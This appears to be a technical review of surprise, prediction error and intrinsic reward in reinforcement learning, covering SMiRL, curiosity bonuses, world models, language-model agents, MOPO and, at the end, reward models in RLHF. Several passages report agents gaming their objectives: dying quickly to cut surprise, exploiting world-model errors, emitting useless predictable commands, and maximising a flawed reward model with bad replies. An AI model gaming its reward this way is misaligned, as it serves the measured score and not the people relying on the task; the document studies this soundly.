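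In Tetris, the model stores the share of steps on which a block has filled each square of the board. If a square has been full on one step in ten, finding it empty adds 0.11 nats of surprise and finding it full adds 2.30. A growing pile fills squares that are usually empty, so surprise stays lower if the agent clears rows and keeps the pile low. Berseth and colleagues used a small board, 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, although it never received a point for clearing a row. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Two novelty-seeking agents got worse during training because they kept building new patterns of blocks.

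SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a moving treadmill, and to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. The novelty seekers threw themselves off the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many different ways to fall. These results are averages over 6 training runs for the games and 12 for the humanoid.

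Penalising surprise did not by itself teach the agents to survive, however, because losing quickly also reduced surprise. In Tetris surprisal is never negative, so a shorter game accumulates less of it, and the agent would stack its pieces in a single tower and lose quickly. In Doom it learned to die as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues therefore made the Doom agent invulnerable during training, and in Tetris they cleared the board after each loss but let the episode continue. SMiRL learned to play well once losing no longer ended the game.

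The penalty also doesn't help an agent find a calm place it has never seen. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room behind doors that move between episodes. Agents trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. Agents that also received a bonus for going to rarely visited locations did reach it. Once trained, they searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later.

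When there was also a task reward, Berseth and colleagues set α, the weight on the surprise term, so that the two terms had a similar magnitude. The agent learned faster in Tetris and in the easier Doom scenario. The gains were larger in the harder Doom scenario and in learning to walk, where the agent also fell much less often. They argue that falling and dying are both bad and unusual, so the surprise penalty gives the agent feedback at every step about outcomes that the task reward punishes only occasionally. Starting the model with eight recordings of walking helped further. In Tetris, starting it with pictures of a checkerboard made the agent build a checkerboard, so a designer can set a goal by choosing the model's starting data.

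### What predictability costs

Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained agents at several weights, so their experiments show how much reward an agent gives up as the penalty grows. Since the entropy rate depends on the whole policy, the agent learns from their proxy for it, which leaves out the randomness in the agent's own choices. For a state x and an action u, the proxy is

s(x,u) = −Σ P(y|x,u) ln P(y|x,u)

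where y ranges over the possible next states.

The agent has no access to P, so it trains a neural network to predict the next state and estimates s from the size of the network's errors. One value function predicts future reward and another predicts future entropy. Each update moves the policy towards more reward and, with weight k, towards less entropy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the error in the proxy shrinks to zero as the network improves.

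They tested the method on simulated walking robots. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the entropy rate, for ten trained agents with 50 test runs each. The first row is PPO, a standard algorithm, trained on reward alone.

| k | Walker (two legs) | Ant (four legs) | Half-cheetah (a flat runner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145; 0.74 | 3,014; 0.52 | 5,192; 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414; −0.16 | 3,185; 0.27 | 5,115; 0.27 |
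| 0.1 | 2,279; −0.20 | 2,634; −0.41 | 5,342; 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794; −1.51 | 1,612; −4.77 | 5,687; −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212; −1.98 | 1,218; −6.44 | 4,463; −0.97 |

The entropy rates are averages of log squared error, so they can be negative. Agents seem able to become a little more predictable without losing reward. At k = 0.05 all three robots became easier to predict, and the changes in reward were far smaller than the spread between runs, which was mostly between 1,000 and 1,700 points. At k = 0.5 the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their reward, while the half-cheetah lost 14%, possibly because a fast, regular gait is easy to predict.

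The ant's typical squared error fell about a thousandfold, but this may be because it hardly walked. At k = 0.5 it stayed upright for an average of 986 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 without the penalty. The standard version of this task gives one point for each step the ant stays upright, so most of the 1,218 points could have come from not falling over.

The effect on reward also depends on the learning algorithm, in ways that can't be predicted from the table above. With a version built on soft actor-critic, another standard method, the ant earned 6,173 points at k = 1 and 5,236 at k = 0.5. A one-legged hopper earned more at k = 0.5, with 2,645 points compared with 1,557 at k = 1.

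How an agent becomes predictable depends on where the uncertainty is. On a simulated highway, cars with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 1, their average speed was 5.05, against 5.62 for PPO. They earned less reward per step (0.71 against 0.77) but more in total, because they crashed less and so drove for longer. At a roundabout, the same penalty made cars drive fast, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and driving fast got them out of it sooner.

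In two small grid worlds, agents penalised for surprise found other ways to reduce uncertainty. One grid had moving obstacles and a switch that stopped them but slightly reduced the agent's reward. The penalised agents consistently used the switch before heading for the goal, while ordinary agents did not learn to. In the other grid, the direct route crossed slippery ground where the agent had a 35% chance of spinning round, and the penalised agents took the dry path instead.

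An agent can also reduce its surprise by encoding less of what it observes. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives an agent an encoder, which turns each observation into a compact code, and a model that predicts the next code from the current code and action. The objective subtracts λ from the reward for every bit that the new observation adds to the prediction. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the total number of bits under a limit, as described in the previous section. A flickering street lamp would not lower the delivery robot's reward if the encoder left the lamp out, whereas Jarne Ornia and colleagues' penalty would lower it as long as the lamp was part of the state.

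Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method earns up to five times the reward of a standard method that compresses each observation separately, at the same number of bits. Both agents in that comparison limit the information they use, so the figure doesn't show how much reward is lost by limiting it. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues ran Eysenbach's method, the ant earned 2,084 points with 2 bits and 5,640 with 5 bits. Its movements were harder to predict than those of their own agents. They call the comparison qualitative, since Eysenbach's method was not designed to minimise the entropy rate.

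### Rewarding surprise

Researchers who reward surprise usually do so to help agents explore, since a reward maximiser that has found a small reward may never look for a larger one. The difficulty is noise, as with the flickering street lamp. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) recounts an example from a well-known 2017 paper on curiosity by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in which an agent keeps watching leaves that move in the wind. This is usually called the noisy television problem, after an agent that never leaves a screen showing static.

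More training or planning further ahead does not remove a surprise-seeking agent's preference for a random display. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can keep such a display running. If the reward is surprisal, the agent's expected reward is the entropy of its own forecast, and even a correct forecast of a random display has high entropy. With four equally likely pictures, the agent expects a reward of 1.39 nats per look for as long as it keeps looking. A count-based bonus does fade. It equals 1/√(N+1) for an observation that the agent has already made N times, so the bonus for seeing a picture for the hundredth time is only 0.1.

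Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the noise before measuring the error. They trained a network to infer from two consecutive observations which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help the network do this, because the agent's actions don't move them. The agent then predicts the features that this network extracts, and the bonus is the prediction error. Tinker and colleagues point out that the method works less well for interactions that the agent rarely experiences.

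Information gain takes a different approach, by subtracting the part of surprise that no amount of learning could remove:

information gain = expected surprisal − expected surprisal if the agent knew the world's true rules

Suppose the delivery robot passes two screens. The first shows heads or tails at random, and the robot knows this. The second always shows the same side, but the robot doesn't yet know which. It gives heads and tails even odds on both screens, so each has an expected surprisal of 0.69 nats. If the robot knew the true rules, expected surprisal would still be 0.69 nats at the first screen but would fall to 0 at the second. The information gain is the difference, which is 0 for the random screen and 0.69 nats for the fixed one. After one look, it is 0 for both. A robot with a bonus for surprisal would stay at the random screen, while one with a bonus for information gain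 would look once at the fixed screen and move on.

Tinker and colleagues tested this difference in simulated mazes, with 360 agents for each combination of rewards. In one maze, a nearby exit always gave a reward of 1, and a distant exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. Agents with no bonus tended to settle on the first exit they found. Agents with both a curiosity bonus and a bonus for varied actions found the better exit most often, whether the curiosity bonus rewarded prediction error or information gain. Information gain was the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about hidden causes before and after each observation.

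The researchers then made the walls near the worse exits change colour at random on every step. Agents with a bonus for prediction error chose the right exit significantly less often, and some walked in circles looking at the walls. The changing walls did not harm agents with a bonus for information gain. The results were similar in a series of three growing mazes, except that agents with bonuses for both prediction error and varied actions coped in one of the mazes.

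This is good evidence that the type of bonus matters, though the experiment favoured information gain in two ways. The noise was always near a wrong exit, so any attraction to it reduced the score. Tinker and colleagues also capped the information bonus at 1 per step, which limits how far any distraction can outweigh the task. They found their settings by extensive brute-force search and left open how the size of the bonus affects an agent's resistance to noise.

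Most later work starts from the same distinction. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some bonuses may never fade where transitions are noisy, and that a lasting bonus can leave the agent with the wrong policy for its task. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) gives teams of agents in noisy environments an information-gain bonus that is designed to fade, so that the team ends up pursuing the external reward.

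However, information gain is often hard to compute. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes a version of Schmidhuber's reward for falling error that uses log-probabilities. This reward equals information gain on average if the agent averages over all the rules the world might follow and starts with the right probabilities for them, but that version is hard to implement. This may be why raw error is still used as a reward. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds a novelty score and a squared prediction error to the task reward without a separate weight, so how curious the agent is depends on the units of the scores.

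### Which environments suit which sign

Penalising surprise taught an agent to play Tetris, where novelty seekers got worse. Curiosity helped agents explore mazes, since an agent that minimises surprise can do so there by standing still. To tell such environments apart, Berseth and colleagues train a surprise minimiser and a novelty seeker, estimate the entropy of the states each one visits, and compare both estimates with the entropy for an agent that acts at random.

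| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
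| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The first three rows are SMiRL's own test environments and the rest are Atari games. In Tetris, random play produces almost as much disorder as deliberate novelty seeking, and a skilled agent can remove a lot of it, so the sum is clearly negative. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable. In Berzerk, a random agent encounters little disorder, a novelty seeker encounters much more, and there is hardly any to remove. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do well in unstable environments and poorly in most Atari games, though Assault and Space Invaders also look unstable.

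Each number comes from three training runs and measures entropy, not game score. Using the numbers as a forecast takes a lot of work, because a designer has to train both kinds of agent to get them. River Raid shows the risk of reading too much into small sums, because the agent trained to reduce entropy there ended up with more of it than the random agent.

The surprise-adaptive agent of Hugessen and colleagues, a team that again included Berseth, makes the comparison during training. After each episode it scores the sign it chose by

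f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states it visited and H_random is the entropy for random behaviour. The choice rule favours the sign with the higher average score, but gives some extra credit to the sign it has tried less. The reasoning is that an agent whose entropy differs greatly from a random agent's must be controlling something.

Over five training runs in each environment, the agent settled on the surprise bonus in a maze and the surprise penalty in Tetris, and did well at both without any task reward. On a large field in the butterfly game, it chose the penalty and caught more than half of the butterflies. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies. When the field was crowded, even a random agent caught many, so avoiding them differed most from random behaviour. The adaptive agent switched to the bonus and its score collapsed. At intermediate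 densities, it alternated between the bonus and the penalty. Each butterfly was worth one point throughout. The agent had correctly measured whether it could raise or lower the entropy, but that measurement did not show which choice would earn more points.

Results were similar in simplified versions of Atari games. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the adaptive agent did about as well as an agent trained on the score, and it also did well in Breakout. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the score visited states with about the same entropy as random agents did, so neither penalising nor rewarding surprise led towards a high score. Berseth and colleagues' table shows that an agent can lower the entropy of the full version of Space Invaders a lot, but apparently that ability is not enough to make the penalty useful.

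Whether penalising or rewarding surprise helps therefore seems to depend on how much disorder the world produces when nobody controls it, and on whether the designer wants outcomes that are more or less orderly than the uncontrolled world. An agent can measure the first without any reward, but it needs the reward, or a designer who understands the task, to learn the second.

### Rewards without a fixed sign

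Susanne Still and Doina Precup suggested an objective in 2012 that doesn't require the choice. In *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, they propose that an agent should maximise its return together with its predictive power, which is the information that its current state and action carry about the next state:

predictive power = H(next state) − H(next state | current state and action)

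The first entropy is high when the agent visits many different states, and the second is low when it can predict what comes next. SMiRL penalises the first, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalise something close to the second. Still and Precup reward the first and penalise the second, so the difference between them matters. If the delivery robot sits in a closed room, both entropies are zero. If it watches a screen that shows one of four pictures at random, both are 1.39 nats, and the difference is again zero. If it makes a round of four stops in a fixed order, the first is 1.39 nats and the second is zero, so the round earns the most. The robot therefore gains nothing from the closed room or the random screen, but it could earn the full amount forever by repeating a round that it already knows perfectly.

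An agent that rewards information gain would tire of the round. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, combine that reward with a penalty for whatever surprise learning cannot remove:

U = information gain − w × irreducible entropy

where w is a positive weight. For the robot with the two screens, the unknown fixed screen is worth 0.69 at first and 0 after one look, while the random screen costs 0.69w every time. The robot explores first and avoids noise afterwards, without ever changing its objective. In the butterfly field, it should learn how the butterflies move and then prefer situations with fewer of them in the air. Hugessen and colleagues' agent has to choose one sign for a whole episode, whereas this one can seek surprise in one part of the world and avoid it in another.

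In practice, Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent replaces the information gain in the formula with a cruder measure, a count of past visits. They considered estimating information gain from the disagreement between several networks, but the networks came to agree so closely that the signal shrank to about one ten-millionth. Because the visit counts keep changing, they freeze the reward for a stretch of training at a time, so that the agent has a fixed task to learn during each stretch. They tried the method on small maze and butterfly grids and left detailed comparisons for a later study. Even with a perfect estimator, both terms are zero in a quiet world that the agent has fully learned. U then gives the agent no reason to act, so an external reward would have to take over.

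Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could use prediction error to choose what to want. His error is the reward prediction error δ, so static on a screen doesn't count. The agent maximises the discounted sum of δ. If its value estimates stay fixed while it acts, the intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves

U = V − V̂

where V is the return that the policy really earns from the starting state and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. For a single goal, V̂ is just a constant, so the agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. The difference appears when it chooses between goals, because it picks the one with the largest U.

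Suppose the delivery robot can either keep its usual route, which earns 10 and which it correctly values at 10, or learn a new district, which would earn 7 but which it values at only 2. The usual route has a U of 0 (10 − 10) and the new district has a U of 5 (7 − 2), so the robot goes to the district. When its estimate reaches 7, the district's U also falls to 0 and the robot looks for another goal. An impossible goal never attracts it, since both V and V̂ are zero. Gershman also considers a mixture, V − (1 − α)V̂. At α = 0.5 the robot still chooses the district, by 6 to 5, but at α = 0.8 it chooses the usual route, by 8 to 6.6.

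Gershman offers evidence that people choose goals somewhat like this. In one experiment he cites, most four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil from a wall took one within easy reach. Children who were invited to make a game of it preferred the pencils they had to jump for. He also notes that earlier algorithms that reward the size of δ, whatever its sign, lead agents towards disappointments as well as pleasant surprises.

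The proposal has not yet been tested on artificial agents, and Gershman says it is not fully worked out as an algorithm. It also has a problem that looks fundamental. To choose the new district, the robot needs information that its estimate of 2 is 5 too low, but it could simply use that information to correct the estimate. If an agent's expectations are well calibrated, its expected future error is zero for every goal, so it would have no reason to prefer one goal over another. The robot would need some separate sign that an estimate is lagging, such as how quickly it has been improving at similar routes.

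## What changes if only the agent's model is trained to reduce error?

Most reinforcement learning systems that make predictions keep prediction error out of the reward, as Dreamer does. Prediction error trains only the agent's world model, or the layers of its neural network that forecasting and acting share. Designers usually write this as a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = L_policy + c·L_pred

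L_policy falls as the policy puts more probability on actions that led to more reward than expected. L_pred is the average prediction error on recorded experience, and c is its weight. Although the combined loss resembles J, c has a different role from λ.

Suppose the robot goes to the market with probability p and otherwise takes the hospital job. The market brings 6 nats of surprise and the hospital 2, so its average error is 6p + 2(1 − p). The robot can lower this by going to the market less often, which reduces p, or by forecasting better, which reduces the 6 and the 2. The same split holds for any agent. If d is how often the agent meets a situation and e is its error there, a small change in average error is

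Σ (change in d)·e + Σ d·(change in e)

A penalty on surprise trains the policy through the first sum. L_pred instead trains the model through the second sum, because the algorithm measures error on experience it has already collected and treats d as fixed.

The gradients show the same thing. A gradient, written ∇, tells the training algorithm how to adjust a set of parameters to change the loss fastest. Let θ be the parameters that only the policy uses, ψ those that only the predictor uses, and φ those that both share. Then

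∇θ L = ∇θ L_policy

∇ψ L = c ∇ψ L_pred

∇φ L = ∇φ L_policy + c ∇φ L_pred

The weight c is absent from the first line. The market gives 4 units more reward than the hospital, so reward pushes p upwards with a strength of 4, whatever c is. With a surprise penalty at λ = 2, the push would be 4 − 2 × 4 = −4, and the robot would drift towards the hospital. But a high c makes the shared layers keep whatever helps with forecasting, such as the positions of stalls and crowds, even before any of it has led to reward. If the policy and the predictor share nothing, c changes only how fast the model learns.

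### Extra prediction tasks

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, an early and influential agent of this kind. UNREAL plays games from the screen, and three extra tasks help train the network it plays with. In the first, reward prediction, it sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. In the second, pixel control, it learns separate policies for changing the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible, but never acts on them. The third further trains its estimates of future reward on stored experience. Reward prediction has a weight of 1, and pixel control has a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 in the 3D games.

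The agent uses the reward predictor only to shape its features. Jaderberg and colleagues could therefore train the predictor on a sample that overrepresented rewards, with a reward in half the examples, without biasing the policy.

On 13 levels of a 3D game called Labyrinth, the average score rose from 54% of an expert human's to 87%. The agent matched the plain agent's best score with about a tenth of the experience. Prediction explains only part of the improvement, since the pixel task trains control. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried training the plain agent to reconstruct the whole image. It learned faster at first but finished with lower scores than it did without an extra task. They attribute this to the network learning to reconstruct irrelevant scenery, while rewarding objects were rarely in view.

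A small weight does not guarantee a gain either. *MERL* (Flet-Berliac and Preux, 2019) added two tasks to PPO: predicting the next state, with a weight of 0.01, and estimating how well the agent's value function fits the returns. Over seven runs, the simulated ant's reward rose from 1,728 to 2,157 and the half-cheetah's from 1,557 to 2,117, while the hopper's fell slightly. In these tests the policy had its own network and both extra tasks trained the value network, so any benefit had to reach the policy through better value estimates.

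Training an agent to predict seems to help most when it learns too little from reward alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests agents that must keep track of a hidden state. In simple cases, PPO learned to infer the state from reward alone, and even an extra task that revealed the true state during training added almost nothing. In a harder case, the agent received an extra signal that gave partial information about the state. Also training it to predict this signal raised its reward only from 0.90 to 0.93, but under conditions unlike those in training, the increase was from 0.61 to 0.80.

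### Learning to act inside the model

Dreamer agents take the separation further, because the policy learns entirely inside the world model. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) identify the model loss of Dreamer's second version as a variational free energy. They hold the model fixed while the policy learns, so that the policy's gradients cannot alter it. The world model therefore minimises free energy while the policy maximises reward.

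The third version comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its model loss has three parts:

- A prediction loss, with weight 1, trains the model to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.
- A dynamics loss, also with weight 1, trains it to predict its next internal code from the past.
- A representation loss, with weight 0.1, adjusts the codes themselves so that they are easier to predict.

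The policy maximises imagined return, with a small bonus for varied actions.

The representation loss could push the model towards codes that contain no information, since these are perfectly predictable. The reconstruction task counters this, because the model can't reconstruct an image from an empty code. Hafner and colleagues also switch off the second and third losses whenever they fall below 1 nat, so simplifying the codes further doesn't lower the total loss. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, and the agent learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

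To find out what shapes the codes, they blocked gradients from either reconstruction or reward and value prediction on 14 tasks. Blocking reconstruction gradients reduced performance far more. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports results on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft whose score favours unlocking new achievements.

| World model trained with | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Image reconstruction (the standard agent) | 14.5% |
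| Neither reconstruction nor a replacement | 3.2% |
| Prediction of the next image's features | 16.2% |
| The same, without gradients from reward prediction | 12.7% |

The model needs a rich prediction target, but the target does not have to be pixels. The difference between 14.5% and 16.2% is within the noise of seven runs, and the feature-predicting agent collected less total reward, 9.8 against 11.7. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes a similar agent that improved on memory and navigation tasks and matched strong competing agents at robot control.

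The world model can also be trained without the task reward. In the experiments of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, one policy explores for intrinsic reward while a second learns the task. In the strictest setting, the task reward updates neither the world model nor the exploring policy. It can update the model, though, in the tests of how quickly the agent adapts to a new task.

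### Language-model agents

In 2026 several groups added prediction losses to the training of agents built on language models. Such an agent types a command, reads the reply and types another. Standard training makes successful commands more likely but doesn't train the model directly on the replies. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that this leaves much of the data unused. Their 8-billion-parameter model often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its training attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares 16 attempts at the same task, so if all 16 fail, they provide no training signal. ECHO also trains the model to predict each reply from the terminal, with c = 0.05, so the model can learn from failed attempts too. This requires no extra attempts, since the replies are already in the transcript.

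Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, vary the weight with success. For each group of attempts at a task, they set

c = 1 − (average return)/(maximum return)

so prediction matters most where the agent is failing. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, use c = 0.02 and have the agent predict only selected parts of each reply. The table gives success rates, or the share of exact answers for the questions.

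| Method | Task and model size | Reward only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | TerminalBench-2.0, 8 billion parameters | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | TerminalBench-2.0, 14 billion | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | WebShop (online shopping), 1.5 billion | 60.6% | 68.6% |
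| Ran and colleagues | Multi-step questions, 1.7 billion | 18.9% | 22.1% |
| Ran and colleagues | WebShop, 1.7 billion | 37.8% | 43.2% |

The doubling on TerminalBench rests on a small number of successes. Each agent tried the benchmark's 89 tasks five times, and the smaller model went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23. A third model, which was first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, gained only one success. The improvement was steadier on Shrivastava and colleagues' own held-out tasks, where the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 54.9% to 63.7%. These models are small by current standards, and Lu and colleagues' gain on ALFWorld shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0 when they moved from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

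ECHO made the models better at prediction. On terminal sessions recorded from a stronger model, it reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Training on reward alone hardly changed the error.

### Where the separation leaks

In a language model, almost every parameter is shared, so the third gradient equation applies to nearly the whole agent. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of c and found that values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2 some runs collapsed, and the agent issued commands whose outputs were easy to predict but useless for the task.

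The loss never rewarded the agent for predictable outputs. Its commands probably become dull because the same weights produce both the forecasts and the commands, so strong training pressure on one disturbs the other. Once the agent starts issuing dull commands, dull replies fill its training data, and the prediction loss does not discourage this.

Training on prediction alone can also improve an agent's performance. Shrivastava and colleagues took a trained agent, removed the reward term and continued training it only to predict. Its success on a set of Python tasks rose by 10.0 points, although it received no feedback on whether its attempts had worked. On another set, its success fell by 3.9 points. In the harder tests, they had to discard attempts with malformed commands because the agent otherwise learned to model its own failures.

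The type of prediction error also matters. Ordinary surprisal pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, and in a web shop many of these are random product codes. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the strength of the push is 1 − p. Lu and colleagues replaced surprisal with the error 1 − p, which reduces the push to p(1 − p). For a product code with p = 0.01, the push drops from 0.99 to about 0.01. They also ignored tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 0.2. With ordinary surprisal, success on WebShop was 57.2%, below the 60.6% of the agent trained on reward alone.

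Even when surprise is taken out of the reward, the policy still determines what data the model learns from. The robot that went to the hospital every day never learned to predict the market, and a robot that goes to the market every day has the same problem with hospitals. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) notes that UNREAL collected its data by pursuing task reward, which gives little guidance when rewards are rare. The paper compares 14 intrinsic rewards for an agent that must choose which of many predictors to train. Simple rewards for the amount of learning worked well, provided that each predictor slowed its own learning when no progress was possible, but they put a prediction signal back into the reward.

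#### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Suppose the robot's model predicts paving stones, shop fronts and passers-by almost perfectly but is wrong about when the canal gate closes. The gate is a tiny part of what the robot sees, so the mistake adds little to L_pred, even though the whole route depends on the gate. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They found that a model's one-step accuracy is not always correlated with better control, and proposed giving more weight to the training data that matters for the task.

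Ran and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. They split each reply into sentences or blocks of a web page and, for each piece, measure how likely the agent's actual next response would be if it had seen only that piece. The agent then learns to predict only the pieces that score well above the average. Their smaller model answered 18.9% of multi-step questions correctly when trained on reward alone, 17.7% when it also predicted whole replies, and 22.1% when it predicted the selected pieces instead. A larger model also improved when it predicted whole replies, but less than when it predicted selected pieces. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can fit the agent's next response without having caused it, and that if the response was a mistake, the method may select whatever supported the mistake.

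*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds prediction targets from the agent's own statements about what it understands and what it is unsure of, and reports better results than predicting the next observation. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a separate model to predict the outcome of each candidate action, then uses the estimated value of those outcomes to train the policy.

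The most awkward evidence comes from *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), in which Che, Yan and colleagues trained language-model agents with prediction as the only reward, then tested them on ALFWorld. One agent was rewarded for matching the true next observation, a second for matching an observation from some other moment, and a third by coin flip.

| Training | Correct predictions | Task success, allowed actions listed | Task success, no list |
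|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

When the actions were listed, training on wrong targets still produced about nine-tenths of the gain from correct ones. Without the list, the agent trained on correct targets did worst of the three. Che and colleagues observed that all the trained agents considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less. Better prediction can't explain this, because the agent trained on wrong targets predicted far worse than the untrained one.

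Lu and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. When they shuffled the observations, the gain on ALFWorld fell from 7.9 points to 2.2, and with random tokens it disappeared. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Che and colleagues compared their agents with a model that had received no such training, so their gains include the benefits of any training of this kind. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with an agent trained on the task reward alone, which presumably had those benefits too. In Che and colleagues' test with listed actions, correct targets beat mismatched ones by about 3 points, compared with about 6 in Lu and colleagues' test. But when Che and colleagues removed the list, correct targets did about 6 points worse than mismatched ones, which the choice of baseline can't explain.

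### Penalising the model's mistakes

A policy that trains inside a model can also exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive down the canal steps, the policy will learn to take them as a shortcut. An agent that keeps acting in the world soon discovers the mistake. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed log of past experience, so it can't test the prediction.

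Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *MOPO* (2020). They train the policy inside the model on the reward

r − λu(s,a)

where u estimates how wrong the model is about action a in situation s. This puts an error term back into the policy's objective, but for a purpose quite unlike that of a penalty on surprise. If the robot's model knew the exact odds of everything in the market, the market would still surprise it every day, while the ideal u would be zero.

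The reasoning behind the penalty starts with a comparison of two returns. Let G be a policy's true return and Ĝ its return inside the model, and suppose the model has the rewards right. Now imagine a run in which the model supplies the first few steps and the real world the rest. Moving the changeover one step later replaces one real transition with a modelled one, which changes the expected return only through the value of the next situation. Adding up all these replacements gives

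Ĝ − G = E_model[Σ γᵗ · γ(V(ŝ′) − V(s′))]

Here ŝ′ is the next situation according to the model, s′ is the next situation in the real world, and V is the true value of continuing with the policy. E_model averages over runs inside the model.

Suppose the values of any two situations differ by at most B. Let d(s,a) be the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event at the next step. Then the expected difference in V is at most B·d(s,a). If u is never smaller than d, it follows that

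G ≥ E_model[Σ γᵗ(r − λu)], with λ = γB

The true return is therefore never lower than the penalised return. Say B is 20, γ is 0.99 and the model's probabilities for the canal steps could be off by 0.1. The penalty is 0.99 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.98 units, so the robot takes the shortcut only if the model predicts it will save more than that.

The bound also limits how much return the agent can lose by being cautious. The policy with the highest penalised return has a true return at least as high as any other policy's true return minus twice that other policy's expected penalty. The penalty counts twice because the model's estimate of the other policy's return may be too low by that amount, and the objective then subtracts the penalty from that estimate. If the logged data cover a good policy well, its penalty is small and the agent should do nearly as well as that policy.

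If λ is zero, the robot takes the canal steps, and if λ is very high, it stays with whatever the log covers best, however poor the reward. The bound is little help in choosing a value between these extremes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, B could be as high as 100, which would make λ about 99 and the agent extremely cautious. Nobody can measure d directly either, so Yu and colleagues trained several models and used the largest spread that any of them predicted, which also includes ordinary noise. They tuned λ by experiment. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cong Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose settings of this kind. The search found combinations that were very different from the hand-tuned ones and performed much better.

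A later result casts doubt on this explanation. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Anya Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true rules of the environment. The agents failed completely, although removing the model error should have helped them. They failed because designers keep imagined runs short to stop errors from building up, so some situations appear only at the end of a run. The agent relies on an estimate of the value of these situations but never gets to correct it. The penalty had been steering agents away from many of them, and it disappeared along with the model error. Part of MOPO's success may therefore come from hiding a fault in how agents estimate value, which a better world model would not fix.

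## Does keeping an agent close to a predictor limit the damage from a flawed reward?

MOPO's penalty protects against mistakes in the world model. Designers of language models also have to deal with mistakes in the reward. Their reward often comes from a reward model, a network that learns from examples which of two replies people prefer. Training against it is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model copies human judgement imperfectly, so a policy that maximises its score may find replies that score well and are bad. Many designers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model as it was before this training. The objective is

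E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

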